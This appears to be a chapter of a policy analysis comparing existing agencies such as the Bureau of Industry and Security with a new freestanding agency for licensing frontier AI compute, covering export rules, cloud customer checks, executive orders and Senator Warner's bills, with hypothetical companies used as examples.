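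## What would an existing agency offer instead?

Congress could give AI licensing to an existing agency, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. BIS already has investigators, chip experts and a licensing system, so it could start work sooner than a new agency. But nearly all its powers depend on a foreign connection, so it can't make an American cloud company check an American customer such as Tern Labs, the hypothetical startup. Congress would have to pass a new law to require such checks, whichever agency it chose.

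### What BIS can already do

BIS decides which foreign buyers may receive advanced American chips. It has roughly 600 employees, including agents who can make arrests, and it often investigates buyers that hide behind shell companies. Export law also lets it put a rule into effect without taking public comments first, which can save months.

BIS's fines suit large orders better than those in S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, which would be $432 million for an order the size of Tern's. S. 5616 would cap fines at $1 million a day, or $90 million over ninety days.

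The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 how quickly it can use export law. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might deploy the models, Reuters (2026) reported. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. That evening, Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to cut off all users in all regions, according to LBC (2026).

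The letter cited two legal powers, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. One lets Commerce set interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for particular exports. Rozenshtein finds the authority plausible. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export law, because Commerce was controlling who could use a model.

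American users lost access only because Anthropic shut the models down for everybody. If Tern employed only Americans and offered its model only to Americans, there would be no export for the same kind of letter to control. The letter also imposed no duty on Amazon, which acted because its customer asked it to.

### The customer check that never took effect

Commerce has been much slower with cloud customers. In January 2021, Trump ordered the department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers had been renting American servers. Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement that they report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule covering both requirements.

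Each provider would have had to adopt a written program for checking customers, certify it to Commerce every year, and make sure that its foreign resellers had one too. Commerce could also have restricted or banned service to particular foreign customers, a power that S. 5616 did not give the government.

Public comments closed in April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule since. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports but not for the identity checks. Nearly six years after Trump's own order on those checks, American cloud companies still seem to have no general duty to identify foreign customers. By comparison, the CFPB, a new agency, had its first major rule in effect just over three years after the law that created it.

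Industry objections and a change of president probably explain the delay better than a lack of staff. An existing agency can start sooner, but it can put a task aside for years because it has other work.

### The November 2026 chip rule

A BIS rule in force since November 19 this year narrows a gap in export restrictions by controlling the chips that go into foreign data centers that rent out computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that such renting was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could therefore rent them in another country.

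According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a license to export advanced chips, or to move them between or within foreign countries, if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

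"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed for Tern's chips, 750 of them would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far below the frontier.

If Halden, the invented cloud company, ships chips to Norway and plans to rent 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese developer, it needs a license. It would still need one if it put 500 chips in each of two linked data centers, because BIS counts linked sites together. It would also need one if it first rented the chips to Norwegians and switched to the Chinese developer later. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

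The bureau said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was aimed at data centers in third countries. The rule appears to leave out data centers in the United States, because a company that buys chips in California and installs them in Virginia exports nothing.

### Why Tern is out of reach

The table shows what each measure would mean for four customers who want to rent 50,000 chips from an American cloud company.

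| Customer | January 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fjordlight, the invented Norwegian developer | The provider would have had to identify it | No license, because Norway is not on the list |
| Fjordlight's Delaware subsidiary | Probably a check, because its owners are foreign | No license |
| A Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese developer | Probably a check, for the same reason | A license if the chips are in a foreign data center |
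| Tern | No check once the provider had established that it was American | No license |

BIS could not cover Tern by rewriting either measure. The 2024 proposal relied on a law about economic emergencies, which covers property and transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The November rule relies on a law about exports. A wholly American startup that rents chips in Virginia involves no foreign interest and no export.

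A January 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register lets some advanced chips go to China if, among other conditions, the buyer has "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. American law can therefore require a Chinese chip buyer to check its remote users, even though it doesn't require an American cloud company to do the same for Tern.

Existing law may give BIS a way to collect information at home. In September 2024 it proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government survey industry, to have American developers and owners of large computing clusters report to it every quarter. The proposal depended on Biden's order and went no further after Trump revoked the order. Under the proposal, BIS would have learned about Halden's clusters, but Halden would not have had to identify Tern.

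### What the White House does without a new law

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examines models under voluntary agreements. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI has experts that a licensing agency would need, but it can't block a release or require developers to take part.

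On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and defense. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners.

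The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance. It covers only the danger of cyberattacks, so it would not apply to a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short. It also notes that the order provides no new money.

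The president's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on October 15. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it then had 120 days, until February 12, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force is commissioning a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. One of its leaders will build a system for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents.

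Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by January 31. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave are not among the six, so most of the largest compute providers have made none of these commitments. The published commitments also concern safety controls and do not address cloud customers.

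Much of this could end quickly, as Biden's AI order did after less than fifteen months.

| Measure | What supports it | What would happen if the president withdrew it? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing | The Commerce Secretary's decision and agreements with developers | The secretary could close CAISI, and its testing would stop |
| Reviews under Executive Order 14409 | The order | The NSA would lose its role in choosing covered models, and the 30-day reviews would end |
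| Super Intelligence Force | The president's decision and companies' pledges | The reporting system would lose its sponsor, and companies could drop their pledges, though contracts with auditors might continue |
| November chip rule | Export law and a published regulation | It would stay in force until BIS changed it |

### Senator Warner's package

Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 package would make some of this permanent and compulsory without creating a new agency. Under his Secure AI Act, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. King & Spalding explain that the developer would hand over the model's files and the software needed to run it. The NSA would test the model and offer guidance, but the developer would not need approval or have to fix anything, and could go ahead even if the NSA had not finished testing.

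The bill defines a frontier model by its dangerous abilities, with no fixed compute threshold. It would require developers to enter their models in a public registry and would make testing mandatory, but it would not require a license. A board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, would choose the tests.

A developer that refused access would owe at least $100,000 a day, the hourly cost of Tern's chips. The Attorney General would first have to give the developer seven days to comply. A developer might therefore release a model, wait for the warning and only then give the NSA access.

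The NSA has secure computers, staff with security clearances, and deep knowledge of hacking. But it also breaks into foreign networks, and it would want to use a model that was good at finding software flaws. That gives it a reason to keep such a model available, or to keep a flaw secret. It would also be an awkward choice to check American cloud customers, because the law restricts what it can collect about Americans.

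Warner's separate data center bill, as King & Spalding describe it, covers taxes, energy, water and public disclosure, and imposes no duties concerning customers. The first report on a large site would be due at least 180 days before it opened, with annual reports after that. Knowingly failing to report could cost up to $100,000 a day. The bill would also generally deny a tax break to AI data centers without a high green-building rating.

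A licensing agency could still use the reports, because they would give it a public list of large sites and six months' notice of new ones. Tern's 50,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, well above the bill's 25-megawatt threshold, so the list would include the site but not Tern's name.

### New or existing?

| | Existing agency | New freestanding agency |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Powers that are already in use, but mostly for other purposes | Only what the new law grants |
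| Staff | BIS has investigators and chip experts, and CAISI has model testers | It must hire or borrow both |
| Access to information | Export records and voluntary tests, but no regular reports on domestic rentals | None until companies start reporting |
| Reach over domestic customers | None without a new law | Depends on the law that creates it |
| Conflicting missions | Commerce promotes exports, and the NSA would want to use the models | Congress could give it safety as its only job |
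| Speed | Days for an export rule, but years for the unfinished cloud rule | Usually at least a year for its first rule |

An existing agency has little legal advantage for customers like Tern, since either kind of agency would need the same new power from Congress. If the law required cloud companies to identify every customer above a certain size, BIS would still have an advantage in staff. It could assign people to check compliance right away, while a new agency would still be setting up. Hawley and Blumenthal also chose an existing agency when they gave their 2025 testing program to the Energy Department.

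Commerce's conflicting missions, like the Atomic Energy Commission's, would be harder to fix. The department's position on chips has also changed with the administration. Biden's administration issued a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips in January 2025, Trump's stopped enforcing it in May, and BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, not BIS. A new agency would also answer to the president, but it would have no export business to protect.

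### The middle course

Congress can also create a new unit inside an existing agency, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors propose to do at Commerce. The FDA's Center for Tobacco Products shows how this can work. In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes under its old powers over drugs and medical devices, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that it lacked the authority. Congress passed a tobacco law in June 2009, and the new center had a director 58 days later.

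The center could use the FDA's lawyers, inspectors and procedures for penalizing companies. The FDA already had a commissioner, so nobody had to wait for the Senate to confirm a new agency head. Congress also wrote into the law a ban on most flavored cigarettes, which took effect after three months.

The FDA did not already have a suitable safety standard or enough tobacco experts for its tobacco center. No cigarette could pass the agency's test for drugs, so Congress wrote a different one based on protecting public health. Fees from tobacco companies paid for the center, but the Government Accountability Office found that by late 2012 the FDA had spent less than half of the $1.1 billion it had collected, partly because hiring took so long.

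Being inside a department also left the center exposed to that department's decisions. In April 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services removed the center's director during mass layoffs, even though industry fees funded the center's work.

A compute unit inside BIS would keep the bureau's investigators, its way of measuring chips and its experience with hidden owners. It would probably lose BIS's fastest procedure, issuing rules without public comment, because that exemption covers export controls, not rules about domestic customers. Congress could extend the exemption or write the first customer checks into the law itself, as it did with the ban on flavored cigarettes.

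Leaving something out of the original law can delay its regulation for years. The 2009 tobacco act covered cigarettes and smokeless tobacco but left the FDA to add other products by rule. The FDA did not add e-cigarettes until 2016, and it authorized the first one in 2021, after companies had been selling them for more than a decade. An AI law that covered only developers could leave cloud companies unregulated for just as long.
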